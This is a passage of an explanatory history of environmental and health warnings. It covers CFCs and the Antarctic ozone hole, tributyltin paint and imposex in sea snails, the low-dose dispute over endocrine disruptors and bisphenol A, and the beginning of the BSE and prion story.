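In his chapter for the European Environment Agency, Joe Farman imagined how a risk assessor would have judged CFCs in 1965. The assessor would have found them safe to handle. He or she might have mentioned that nobody knew what happened to CFCs in the atmosphere, but would have added that thirty years of releases had done no apparent harm. Farman thought the assessor would surely have dismissed the old laboratory papers, because at the relevant heights there would be at least 10,000 times more ozone than CFCs. That reasoning fails because each chlorine atom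 can destroy many ozone molecules, one after another. If each atom destroyed only one, the two chlorine atoms in each molecule of CFC-12 could remove at most 0.02% of the ozone.

Nobody in 1965 had thought of the harm, but they could have noticed that they didn't know where the gas was going. The British scientist James Lovelock found out using a detector he had invented, which could measure minute traces of CFCs. He was interested in the gases because he thought they would be useful for tracking the movement of air. In 1973 he and two colleagues reported CFCs all over the world, in amounts that meant virtually everything ever released was still in the air. They wrote that the gases posed no conceivable hazard. This is strong evidence of ignorance about the harm, because Lovelock knew more about CFCs in the air than anyone else.

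Other scientists had already been warning since 1970 that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust of supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer. The United States gave up its supersonic airliner, and there were never more than forty Concordes and Russian Tupolevs combined.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, asked what became of the gas that Lovelock had measured. They found nothing in the lower atmosphere that would remove it, and in June 1974 they argued in print that it would rise, break up and destroy ozone. Another American group, led by Ralph Cicerone, published similar calculations a few months later. The speed of this work supports the agency's view that the ignorance was societal. A crucial fact, that CFCs were accumulating, became public only the year before the warning, whereas the facts needed to predict DDT's build-up in food chains had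 been in print for about a decade before anyone combined them.

### Spray-can bans and shrinking estimates

The paper attracted little attention until later that year, when Rowland and Molina told a meeting of the American Chemical Society that CFCs should be banned in products such as deodorant and hairspray. Some consumers boycotted sprays. American regulators issued rules against CFC propellants in 1977, although the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates the rules to 1978. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar action. The American Clean Air Act of 1977 required only a "reasonable expectation" of harm.

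The European Community did less. In 1980 it froze its factories' capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12 and required the use of these chemicals in spray cans to fall 30% from the 1976 level. The freeze had hardly any effect because most of the factories were running well below capacity. Makers of plastic foam were also using more CFCs, which soon cancelled out the reduction from spray cans. Even so, Farman called the bans and the European measures the first and last clear use of the precautionary principle in the history of the ozone problem, because governments took no other action before the evidence was compelling.

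In a full-page newspaper advertisement in 1975, Du Pont promised to stop producing CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. It denied until 1986 that such evidence existed. But the industry also paid for a good deal of ozone research, and in the early 1980s the findings seemed increasingly to favor its position. The US National Academy of Sciences had estimated in 1979 that continued releases would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. It lowered the estimate to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. Observers had found no significant trend in ozone either. Willi and colleagues note that scientists expected no noticeable loss until the middle of the twenty-first century.

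An official who followed the research closely in 1984 would therefore have had good grounds for thinking that the problem was small and distant.

### The hole over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had been measuring ozone from the ground at its Halley station since the 1950s, for reasons unrelated to CFCs. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, where 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. Halley's October readings, taken early in the Antarctic spring, used to be about 300 units but had fallen below 200 by 1983. Farman and his colleagues Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published the decline in *Nature* in May 1985 and suggested that chlorine from CFCs was the cause.

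About a third of the ozone over Halley was disappearing every spring, while the latest forecasts were for a worldwide loss of a few per cent in the distant future. Scientists had also expected the first losses in the tropics, 30 to 50 kilometres up, because the reaction that sets chlorine free again needs single oxygen atoms. But over Antarctica the ozone was vanishing mostly below 25 kilometres, where single oxygen atoms are scarce and nearly all the chlorine should have been locked up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which don't harm ozone.

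In 1986 the American chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that clouds were releasing the chlorine. The process, as scientists now understand it, has four steps:

1. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, cuts off the air over Antarctica. The air becomes so cold, below about −78 °C, that clouds form even in the very dry stratosphere.
2. The two harmless compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles: HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃.
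3. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into single atoms, which react with ozone to form ClO.
4. Pairs of ClO molecules join together, and sunlight breaks up the pairs and frees the chlorine, so the cycle continues without single oxygen atoms.

The modellers had included only reactions between gases, and so could not have predicted the hole however accurately they measured the rates.

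Some scientists thought that ozone-poor air was rising and replacing the air over the pole, and others blamed the solar cycle. Farman answered the first idea with his own weather records, which showed no change in winds or temperatures over the years when ozone fell. In August and September 1987, NASA flew aircraft from Chile into the hole. According to the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, these flights provided the definitive evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone and that the clouds played a role.

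### What happened to the satellite data

A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978, and many writers have asked why NASA did not report the hole first. The European Environment Agency wrote in its summary of lessons from the 2001 cases that the satellite results "were considered suspect and set aside". In the popular version of the story, software rejected the low values as errors, and NASA's scientists found them only when they went back to the data after Farman's paper.

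RealClimate compared this story with the recollections of the NASA team and with documents from 1984. The software did flag any reading below 180 Dobson units. Nobody had seen a value below 200 before 1983, so the team had not calibrated the instrument for values that low. But flagged readings stayed in the records. In August 1984, when the team started processing the data for October 1983, they noticed a large increase in flagged readings over Antarctica and investigated.

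The NASA team suspected a faulty sensor and compared its readings with the only current Antarctic measurements that were publicly available, from the South Pole. Those readings were about 300 units, which suggested that the satellite was wrong. The South Pole readings were the ones in error, because somebody had read the wrong channels on the instrument, but the group responsible did not report this until 1986. The NASA team still decided by December 1984 that the low values were real, and submitted an abstract to a conference in Prague in August 1985, but Farman's paper came out in May, before the conference.

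The abstract is the best evidence, since it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. In an interview for the British Library, Farman complained that the software was flagging something like 70% of the October data and no one was looking at it. His complaint may be fair for the ten months before August 1984, but the abstract shows that it wasn't true afterwards. Farman's chapter for the agency says that NASA scientists re-examined the flagged values before his paper appeared, so the agency's editors could have found a better account elsewhere in their own book.

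The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi also presented low ozone readings, from the Syowa station, at a conference in Greece in 1984. According to Martin Heimann, who commented on the RealClimate article, people there told Chubachi to check the calibration. Shanklin's group had written to NASA in October 1983, but the letters did not bring the two sets of data together. From late 1983 to early 1985, the hole was a case of institutional ignorance, caused by poor communication and one misread instrument. The delay probably did little harm, because negotiations on controlling CFCs were going slowly in any case.

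### The road to Montreal

Governments had begun negotiating in 1981. The United States wanted to restrict particular uses of CFCs, while European governments wanted to cap production capacity. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, promising to cooperate on research and share information but not to limit CFCs. They learned of the ozone hole two months later. Du Pont accepted the need for some controls in September 1986, and on 16 September 1987 twenty-six countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which provided for freezing consumption of the main CFCs and then halving it by the end of the century.

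Participants disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, presented the treaty as a precaution. The Open University says that governments reached agreement before there was evidence linking the hole to CFCs, and that some negotiators say the hole played little part. The final proof did come later, when NASA announced the results of its flights about two weeks after the signing, but an American expedition in 1986 had already found much evidence that the cause was chemical. Farman thought that events had overtaken the negotiators. The timing supports his view, since four years of talks before the hole was reported produced no limits, although the Vienna delegates had already hoped to have a protocol ready by 1987.

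The original 1987 Montreal Protocol was too weak to repair the ozone layer. Governments strengthened it in 1990 and 1992, but only further changes in 1995 ensured that chlorine in the atmosphere would eventually return to its late-1970s level. The treaty worked because governments could keep tightening it, and because a fund set up in 1990 helped poorer countries pay to comply. Governments have now phased out almost 99% of the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals, though some of the substitutes warm the climate.

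CFCs also trap heat strongly, as the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan pointed out in 1975. Willi and colleagues calculated that if the world had acted that year on the warnings about both ozone and warming, there would have been less ozone loss, a smaller Antarctic hole, an earlier recovery and less warming. Some of their assumptions look generous, though they call them conservative. For example, they assume that manufacturers halved the CFCs in insulating foam from 1975, using methods that German firms announced only in 1989. Their assumption about spray cans is much safer, because North American companies had replaced nearly all the CFCs in them by 1978.

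### Recovery, and the four dates

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the forecasts from their 2022 assessment. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The concentration of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared.

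Scientists have published the executive summary of the next edition, and the full report is expected at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research on how leaks of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories still use as raw materials, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

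The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The 2026 hole had an average area of 9.6 million square miles, and it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

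The decisive harm is the loss of ozone, and its dates are:

1. first wide use: the 1930s in refrigerators, and from 1947 in spray cans;
2. first evidence of any harm: 1985;
3. first published statement that the decisive harm was possible: 1974;
4. first effective action: 1987, after partial bans from 1977.

Scientists worked out that CFCs would destroy ozone eleven years before anyone reported a clear loss, so governments had a warning before anyone was known to have been harmed. This order is the reverse of that for asbestos, DDT, PCBs and DES. But Chubachi, Farman and the NASA team all measured the Antarctic hole before anyone had published a reason to expect it.

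## Tributyltin and hormone disruption, 1970s to now

Female sea snails near harbours were growing penises, and biologists described this about ten years before they knew the cause was tributyltin (TBT), an ingredient of boat paint. TBT has this effect at about one nanogram (a billionth of a gram) per litre of water, roughly a thousandth of the lowest level that early tests had suggested was harmful.

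### The oysters of Arcachon

Barnacles and seaweed slow a ship and can raise its fuel use by half. Paint makers began adding tributyltin (TBT) to hull paints in the 1960s to kill these growths, and in the 1970s it replaced copper in much of the market because it worked better.

Arcachon Bay, on the Atlantic coast of France, had about 1,000 hectares of oyster beds and, by the early 1980s, some 15,000 pleasure boats in summer. Its growers also collected young oysters, by setting out tiles for the drifting larvae to settle on, and supplied them to the rest of the country. From 1977 to 1981 hardly any larvae settled. Many adult oysters grew thick shells with jelly-filled chambers, and the worst were shaped like balls and impossible to sell. The harvest fell from 10,000 tonnes in 1979 to 3,000 in 1981.

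Biologists suspected the water because larvae died within days in the bay but developed normally in clean water in the laboratory, and oysters were still breeding in neighbouring areas to the north. In *Observations complémentaires sur les causes possibles des anomalies de la reproduction*, His, Maurer and Robert tested two other possible causes, the fresh water entering the bay and the sediment on its shore. Neither affected the growth of the algae that oyster larvae eat, but paint containing TBT did.

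The deformed shells provided better evidence. *Ecotoxicological Effects of Organotin Compounds on Oyster Culture* (Alzieu and Heral, 1984) describes an experiment with five batches of healthy oysters. One batch went into a marina with room for 300 boats, one into a river and three into tanks of seawater. One tank was clean, and the other two each held a panel coated with TBT paint, one of 50 square centimetres and the other of 500. The oysters in the marina developed the same jelly-filled chambers after 100 days, and those with the small panel developed them after 110. Those with the large panel died within a month, while those in the river and the clean tank survived. Because marinas contain many pollutants, the tanks were needed to show that the paint alone could cause the deformity.

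Alzieu, Heral and Dreno, in *Les peintures marines antisalissures et leur impact sur l'ostréiculture*, estimated the growers' losses from 1977 to 1983 at 880 million francs, based on the growers' own reports. Sales of TBT paint for the bay's boats came to about 2 million francs in 1981. Seven years of sales at that rate would total 14 million francs, about a sixtieth of the losses.

In January 1982 the French government restricted TBT paint on small boats along the Channel and Atlantic coasts, at first for three months. By September it had banned the paint on most boats under 25 metres. Larvae settled well that summer, and the harvest reached 12,000 tonnes in 1984.

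### Male organs in female snails

Two biologists had seen the other effect of TBT more than ten years earlier, but neither knew what caused it. In 1970 Blaber reported penis-like growths on female dogwhelks, a common snail of rocky shores, in Plymouth Sound in England, and noted that the growths were more frequent near the harbour. In 1971 Smith described the same thing in American mud snails and called it **imposex**, because male features were imposed on a female.

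Imposex also appeared at Arcachon in 1970, in a snail called the oyster drill, which soon almost vanished from the bay. Oyster growers did not regret the loss, because the snail eats oysters. In *Tributyltin (TBT) antifoulants*, a chapter in the agency's first volume, Santillo, Johnston and Langston suspect that the authorities would have done little if only the snails had been harmed.

Smith identified the cause in 1981 after testing paints, disinfectant, detergent, leaded petrol and exhaust fumes on mud snails. Only TBT and paints containing it produced imposex. But the mud snails still bred normally, so the discovery seemed curious but not threatening.

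Dogwhelks turned out to be less fortunate. Bryan, Gibbs and colleagues (1986), in *The Decline of the Gastropod Nucella lapillus Around South-West England*, examined several thousand from more than 80 sites and found imposex in every population. They measured its severity by comparing the bulk of the female's penis with the male's, and because bulk goes with the cube of length, they used

degree of imposex = (female length ÷ male length)³ × 100%

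A female with a 3 mm penis, where males average 3.8 mm, would score 49%. The score rose from under 5% in 1969–70 to 67% in 1985 on the shore below the team's laboratory in Plymouth. Four preserved females that had spent nine months in Plymouth Sound in 1935–36 showed no sign of penis growth.

Bryan and his colleagues also produced imposex deliberately. When they kept dogwhelks for 120 days in water containing TBT from a painted rod, the imposex score rose from 2% to 41%, while the score for snails in ordinary seawater stayed below 6%. They also painted the shells of snails on a clean shore. Two TBT paints raised the score from 1.6% to about 60% in 118 days, and yacht enamel had no effect.

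| TBT in the water (ng/l) | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 0.5 to 2.4 | Imposex begins in dogwhelks |
| Under 2 | Oyster shells begin to deform |
| 3 to 5 | Female dogwhelks begin to become sterile |
| 10 | Almost all female dogwhelks are affected |
| 20 | Upper limit for normal development of oyster larvae |
| Over 100 | Usual summer level in British marinas in the 1980s |

The first row is a range because estimates differ. Bryan and his colleagues put the starting point at 1 ng/l of tin, equivalent to 2.4 ng/l of the TBT compound they referred to. *Recovery from TBT pollution in English Channel environments* puts it at 0.5 ng/l of TBT.

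In a badly affected female, the new male tissue can block the duct through which the eggs leave. The adults survive, so a shore can have plenty of snails for years even though they produce no young. Bryan's team found many such populations, made up almost entirely of old animals, and signs of decline along at least 100 km of coast.

### How TBT does it

For years, most biologists thought that TBT raised the snails' testosterone by blocking aromatase, the enzyme that turns testosterone into oestrogen in vertebrates. *RXR Expression in Marine Gastropods with Different Sensitivity to Imposex Development* lists two other proposed mechanisms, one involving a factor that controls penis growth and the other a small signalling molecule from the nervous system.

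These explanations have largely been displaced by one involving the retinoid X receptor, a protein that helps switch genes on when a suitable molecule binds to it. TBT binds to this receptor, as does 9-cis retinoic acid, a relative of vitamin A with a very different structure from TBT. The best evidence is that injecting female snails with 9-cis retinoic acid, which contains no tin, also gives them male organs. Mengeling and Furlow (2026) describe this result in *Retinoid-X receptor action and disruption in development* and note that the snails' own receptor binds the acid. Molluscs also appear to lack both aromatase and a receptor for testosterone, which is a problem for the testosterone theory.

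The agency's 2001 chapter attributes imposex to interference with steroid hormones. Santillo and his co-authors add that the danger at low doses would have been clear if scientists had understood the mechanism earlier. But an investigator who trusted the theory of the time would have looked for changes in testosterone, and might have judged a chemical safe if it acted on the retinoid X receptor instead. This receptor evolved very early, and animals from placozoans (tiny creatures without nerves or muscles) to humans have it. *Of Retinoids and Organotins* (Fonseca, Ruivo and colleagues, 2020) links it to TBT's disturbance of fat metabolism in several other groups of animals.

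### Restrictions and recovery

In 1985 the British government restricted sales of TBT paint and set a target of 20 ng/l for coastal water. *Changes in periwinkle (Littorina littorea) populations following the ban on TBT-based antifoulings* (Matthiessen, Waldock and colleagues, 1991) reports that officials based the target on Pacific oysters, whose shells thickened severely above that level. The target was at least four times the concentration that sterilises dogwhelks. In 1987 Britain banned TBT paint on boats under 25 metres and on fish farms, and two years later it replaced the target with a standard of 2 ng/l. The United States restricted the paint on small boats in 1988, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand followed in 1989. A ban across the European Community took effect in 1991.

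All these governments exempted large ships. Officials assumed that ships spent most of their time at sea, where the TBT would be diluted, and they saw no easy way to enforce a ban on foreign vessels. But ships also come into port and need cleaning. Washing down one naval frigate released about 100 grams of TBT, not counting what remained in the paint chips, which is enough to contaminate 50 billion litres of water at 2 ng/l. In the 1990s Dutch researchers found imposex in whelks in the open North Sea, with more of it where shipping was heavier.

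The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, decided in 1994 that no further controls were necessary. North Sea governments pressed for a worldwide ban the following year, and in 2001 the organization adopted a treaty that prohibits TBT on ships' hulls. The treaty came into force in September 2008.

Snails have recovered well in much of Europe. Tracy Vence reported in *The Scientist* that imposex had fallen dramatically since 2008. Dogwhelks are slow to return to shores where they have died out, because their young hatch as crawling snails and don't drift in from elsewhere. In parts of Latin America and South Africa, boat owners were still using TBT paint around 2020. Some of the replacements for TBT have also caused harm. In *Booster biocide antifoulants*, a chapter of the agency's second volume, Price and Readman ask whether history is repeating itself with the chemicals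 that manufacturers added to copper paints after TBT. One of them, the weedkiller Irgarol 1051, has spread through estuaries and harms water plants.

### What people did not know and what they assumed

In 1970 nobody knew that TBT could make a female snail grow male organs, and no published work on TBT suggested it. *Status and Trends in the Levels of Imposex in Marine Gastropods*, an assessment by OSPAR, the body that administers the treaty protecting the north-east Atlantic, explains that researchers in the 1970s tested whether TBT killed animals quickly. Such tests could not have revealed a slow change in living animals.

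TBT's danger to snails was better known. Health workers in the tropics used it to kill the freshwater snails that carry bilharzia, a parasitic disease. In 1974 Ritchie and two colleagues reported that one of these species laid significantly fewer eggs at 1 ng/l, about the level at which dogwhelks develop imposex. Bryan's team cited this paper in 1986, but the officials who set the British target a year earlier don't seem to have taken it into account. So the ignorance about snails' extreme sensitivity was partly institutional, unlike the ignorance about imposex, which was societal until 1981.

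The mistake about persistence was also different, because people could have checked what they assumed. They first predicted that TBT would break down quickly, and in surface water its half-life can be as short as six days. But TBT also sticks to particles and sinks. Matthiessen and his colleagues report a half-life of 1.9 years in mud without oxygen. At that rate, 2.6% of the TBT remains after ten years. In seawater at 5 °C, where the half-life is 60 to 90 days, it would fall to the same level in about a year. It was already known from DDT that a chemical can leave the water by sticking to mud, and a laboratory could have tested TBT for this before it was used on boats.

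### Endocrine disruptors and the shape of the curve

By 1990 biologists in several fields had found that some chemicals, including DES in humans and DDT in birds, interfered with hormones. In 1991 the American zoologist Theo Colborn invited about twenty of these biologists to compare results at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Scientific American's *Toxicology* credits the biologist Frederick vom Saal and his colleagues with coining the term endocrine disruptor. In 1996 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to screen pesticides for oestrogen-like effects.

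Some of these scientists also challenged the way regulators set safe doses. Toxicologists usually give groups of animals several high doses, find the highest one that does no visible harm, and divide it by 100 to allow for differences between species and between people. This works if harm never decreases as the dose rises. In the simplest case there is a threshold, T, below which nothing happens:

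harm = 0 if d ≤ T, and b(d − T) if d > T

where d is the dose and b is the slope. A curve that rises and then falls, or the reverse, is called **non-monotonic**. A hormone-like chemical might produce one if cells respond to it at low doses but shut down their receptors when there is too much of it. For example:

harm = 40% × d/(d + 1) × 100/(d + 100)

The first fraction is the share of receptors the chemical occupies, which rises towards 1. The second is how strongly the cells still respond, which falls towards 0.

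Suppose an invented chemical damages the liver along a threshold curve, with T at 20,000 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight a day and one more animal in a hundred affected for every further 1,000 µg. It also damages fertility along the non-monotonic curve:

| Daily dose (µg/kg) | Liver damage | Fertility damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 19.8% |
| 10 | 0% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 0% | 19.8% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 3.6% |
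| 10,000 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 0.04% |

A toxicologist tests the three doses at the bottom of the table (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 µg) on groups of 25 rats. The liver damage at 100,000 µg is obvious, but the fertility damage at 1,000 µg affects on average fewer than one rat in the group, so the toxicologist misses it. The toxicologist therefore records 10,000 µg as harmless, divides by 100 and declares 100 µg safe, although that dose damages the fertility of one animal in five. Dividing by 1,000 to be more cautious would make matters worse, because it would permit 10 µg, which harms one in three. Keeping the damage under 1% would require a limit of about 0.025 µg.

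In Bryan's data, imposex increased steadily with the amount of tin in the snails' bodies, so the data don't support such curves, although TBT is sometimes used as an argument for them. The early tests of TBT failed because they measured deaths, in the wrong species, over too short a time.

### When the exposure happens

Both formulas also leave out timing. An oyster larva needs cleaner water than an adult, and thalidomide deforms an embryo only during a few weeks of pregnancy. Suppose two women each take in 280 µg of a chemical during a forty-week pregnancy, one at 1 µg a day throughout and the other at 20 µg a day for two weeks. Their average doses are identical. But if the fetus's reproductive organs form during those two weeks, the second fetus receives twenty times as much as the first while they form. If the organs form at another time, the second fetus receives none during that period.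 A test on adult animals would miss this difference.

### Low doses in dispute

Low-dose effects do not surprise endocrinologists. Natural hormones work at very low concentrations, and a chemical that imitates one adds to a hormone already active in the body, so there may be no dose too low to have an effect. Some hormones and drugs also have opposite effects at low and high doses.

Many toxicologists accept that this can happen in a dish of cells but doubt that it often harms whole animals. They mainly object that the curves don't reappear when others repeat the experiment. A study that measures twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one. If one occurs at a low dose, the results look just like a non-monotonic curve.

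Bisphenol A (BPA) has been the main test of these arguments. In the 1930s Charles Dodds, who later made DES, found that BPA acted as a weak oestrogen. It never became a drug, but manufacturers used it from the 1950s to make hard clear plastic and the linings of food cans, and small amounts leak into food. In 1997 vom Saal's group reported that very low doses given to pregnant mice enlarged the prostates of their male offspring. Two industry laboratories repeated the experiment and found no enlargement.

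In *Bisphenol A*, their chapter for the agency's second volume, Gies and Soto side with the endocrinologists. FoodNavigator's *Industry and independent studies on BPA “deviate strongly”, say experts* (2013) quotes their claim that industry-sponsored studies need doses "orders of magnitude higher to produce any effects". This pattern is good reason to distrust industry's studies, but it doesn't show that every low-dose finding is right. Soto had reported that low doses altered the mammary glands of mice, so the agency had again given a chapter to a participant in the dispute.

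### The CLARITY study

American government agencies tried to settle the question with a joint project called CLARITY, which began in 2012. An FDA laboratory gave rats one of five daily doses of BPA, from 2.5 to 25,000 µg per kilogram. Some rats received it for up to two years and others only until weaning, to test whether timing mattered. University scientists, who did not know which dose each rat had received, examined organs from rats raised in the same programme.

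The government's main report, in 2018, found minimal effects distinguishable from chance. But among the rats dosed only until weaning, those on the lowest dose had significantly more mammary tumours than the untreated rats, while those on higher doses did not. FDA scientists gave this result little weight because the tumours didn't increase with dose. An endocrinologist would not dismiss it for that reason. Several of the university groups also reported changes at the lowest dose, in the brain and other organs.

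CLARITY could not settle the dispute because the two sides had never agreed on what would count as a real effect. Counting only effects that grow with dose excludes every non-monotonic curve, while counting any isolated difference includes many that arise by chance. A large new experiment on the lowest dose alone, with mammary tumours named in advance as the outcome, would have been more informative.

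The argument also became personal. In Environmental Health News' *Exposed*, the FDA scientist Daniel Doerge accuses the academics of "tribal dynamics". The article also criticizes the FDA's recommended tests as having hardly changed since the early 1980s.

### Europe's limit and the ban

In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA from 4 µg per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. It relied on a study in which BPA increased Th17 immune cells in young mice exposed through their mothers. EFSA calculated that the equivalent dose for people was 8.2 nanograms, divided it by 50 for uncertainty and rounded the result. The new limit supports the endocrinologists' claim that BPA acts at very low doses, but not their claim that its dose-response curve is non-monotonic, because the calculation didn't depend on such a curve.

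Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment and the European Medicines Agency both objected that an increase in Th17 cells is not a disease and that nobody had shown that it leads to one. The German institute proposed a limit of 0.2 µg, a thousand times higher than EFSA's. The toxicology consultancy bibra thinks such a gap threatens the credibility of the whole field, since toxicologists normally worry when their limits differ by more than a factor of ten.

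Whether Europeans' BPA intake counts as unsafe depends on which limit is used. EFSA found that they were taking in 20 to 200 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, roughly 100 to 1,000 times its new limit. Nearly all of them were within the German limit.

*The Conflict between Regulatory Agencies*, by vom Saal, Antoniou and colleagues, and *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)*, by Zoeller, Birnbaum and colleagues, both defended EFSA. These are not independent opinions, because at least ten of the second paper's eleven authors also signed the first.

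The European Union banned BPA in baby bottles in 2011. In December 2024 the European Commission extended the ban to food packaging and other materials that touch food, citing EFSA's opinion. It gave manufacturers of most products until July 2026 to comply, and some makers of cans until January 2028.

### The four dates

For TBT the decisive harm is imposex, which drove the worldwide ban, although the oysters prompted the first restriction. Its dates are:

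1. first wide use: the early 1970s;
2. first evidence of any harm: 1970, imposex of unknown cause;
3. first published statement that TBT might cause imposex: 1981;
4. first effective action: 1982 in France for small boats, and 2008 worldwide for ships.

*Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* calls the official response slow because France acted more than a decade after the first reports of harm, which concerned snails. Alzieu and his co-authors point out that France acted within months of the proof of harm to oysters. Both are right because they measure the delay from different evidence.

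## BSE and the infectious protein, 1982 to 1996

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread through British cattle in the 1980s and 1990s through feed made partly of dead animals. People then caught a human form, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (vCJD), from contaminated beef products, and it has killed 178 people in Britain. The infectious agent is a misshapen protein, and in 1980 most biologists would have said that a protein couldn't infect anything. British officials still recognised a possible danger to people as soon as they knew about the sick cattle, so the harm was easier to foresee than the unfamiliar agent might suggest.

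### An infection without genes

In 1980 every infectious agent that biologists understood had genetic material, made of DNA or RNA, which it had to copy to multiply and establish an infection. Bacteria copy it themselves, while viruses use the machinery of the cells they infect. Even viroids, the simplest agents then known, are loops of RNA. Cells make proteins by following genetic instructions, and nobody had seen a protein make more of itself.

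Scrapie, a brain disease that makes sheep rub off their wool against fences, did not fit easily into this scheme. In the 1930s British vets vaccinated sheep against another disease with an extract of sheep tissue. They had treated the extract with formalin, which inactivates ordinary viruses, but more than 1,500 of the sheep developed scrapie. In 1967 Tikvah Alper and her colleagues in London reported that scrapie material stayed infectious after a dose of ultraviolet light that should have destroyed any genes in it.

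The same year, the mathematician J. S. Griffith suggested that an animal's own cells might make a protein that can fold into two shapes, and that the abnormal shape might make normal molecules refold to match it. The abnormal protein could then multiply without genes of its own, because the animal would supply the normal protein. In 1982 Stanley Prusiner, a neurologist in San Francisco, reported that treatments that damage proteins made scrapie material less infectious, while treatments that damage DNA and RNA did not. He called the agent a **prion**, from "proteinaceous infectious particle", though he still allowed for a tiny gene hidden inside the protein. Three years later, researchers found that healthy animals carry the gene for the prion protein, as Griffith's idea required.

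Prions multiply in four steps:

1. Healthy nerve cells make the normal protein, which contains several spiral sections.
2. Misfolded copies have flattened chains that stack on top of one another.
3. A normal molecule that meets the end of a stack flattens and joins it.
4. The stack eventually breaks, and both pieces go on growing.

If M is the number of misfolded molecules and N the number of stacks, then in the simplest case

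rate of change of M = kN

rate of change of N = bM

where k is the number of molecules each stack gains in a day and b is the number of breaks a day per molecule. More stacks capture more molecules, and longer stacks break more often, so M grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(√(kb) × t). Suppose it doubles every two months (an invented rate). An infection would grow a billionfold in thirty doublings, or five years, which is about how long BSE takes to make a cow ill. A year before that, the cow would look healthy and have only 1/64 of the final amount. Its immune system does not attack the protein, which is its own, so a vet cannot test its blood for antibodies.

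Heat and disinfectants destroy most germs by damaging their genes, their outer membranes or the shape of their proteins. A prion has no genes or membrane, and its stacked protein chains hold together so tightly that some prions survive cooking, formalin and digestive enzymes. Hospitals need strong bleach, caustic soda or steam at about 134 °C to destroy them.

Many scientists resisted the idea of prions into the 1990s, for good reasons. Scrapie has many strains. In genetically identical mice, one strain may kill sooner than another or damage different parts of the brain, and it keeps these traits as researchers pass it from mouse to mouse. Strains of a virus differ because their genes differ, and it was hard to see how a protein could store the same kind of information. Purified samples also contained about 100,000 protein molecules for every infectious dose, so they might have contained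 an undetected virus as well.

Researchers later found that the same protein can misfold in several ways and each shape copies itself. In 1993 a Swiss group reported that mice without the gene for the protein did not get scrapie. Prusiner won a Nobel Prize in 1997, though a few researchers kept looking for a virus.

### How the feed spread the disease

Renderers cook slaughterhouse waste to separate the fat from a protein-rich powder called meat and bone meal. Farmers have fed such products to animals since at least the start of the twentieth century, according to van Zwanenberg and Millstone's chapter in the agency's first volume, *'Mad cow disease' 1980s–2000*. In 1979 a Royal Commission recommended minimum standards for rendering because of the germs in the feed. The incoming Conservative government withdrew the proposed rules, which it considered unnecessary and too restrictive. The main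 worry at the time was salmonella, which is much easier to destroy than a prion, so the rules might not have prevented BSE.

Pathologists at the government's veterinary laboratory in Weybridge identified BSE in 1986, from microscopic holes in cows' brains like those that scrapie causes in sheep. By the end of 1987 the epidemiologist John Wilesmith had traced it to meat and bone meal. Renderers were turning infected cattle into feed that infected more cattle. Later experiments showed that just one milligram of infected brain could give a calf the disease.

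*BSE achieving negligible risk status* (2025), from the British government's animal health agency (APHA), reports more than 36,000 cases in 1992, the peak year, and more than 180,000 in total for the United Kingdom. These figures leave out infected cattle that went to slaughter before they showed symptoms.

In June 1988 the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food announced a ban on feeding ruminant protein to cattle and other ruminants. Farmers could still feed it to pigs and poultry, which ate most of it, because a wider ban would have closed renderers' main market. Traces of the banned protein kept getting into cattle feed from other feed for about six more years, and more than 40,000 cattle born after the ban developed BSE. British exports of meat and bone meal to the rest of the European Community roughly doubled, from 12,553 tonnes in 1988 to 25,005 tonnes in 1989.

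### The Southwood committee and the argument from scrapie

The ministry had to promote farming and the food industry as well as protect consumers. For more than a year it told few outsiders about BSE, and it did not inform the government's Chief Medical Officer until March 1988. He insisted on a committee of experts, which met that June under the zoologist Richard Southwood.

At its first meeting, the committee demanded that visibly sick cattle be kept out of food and that the government compensate farmers. Until then, most of the roughly 1,200 cattle known to have had the disease had gone into human food. Officials had proposed the same measure in February, but the minister, John MacGregor, rejected it. His private secretary explained that MacGregor could not see where the offsetting savings would come from and thought the measure would make exporting harder. Compensation would have cost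 at most £1,000 per animal, or about £1.2 million (van Zwanenberg and Millstone say £1.5 million).

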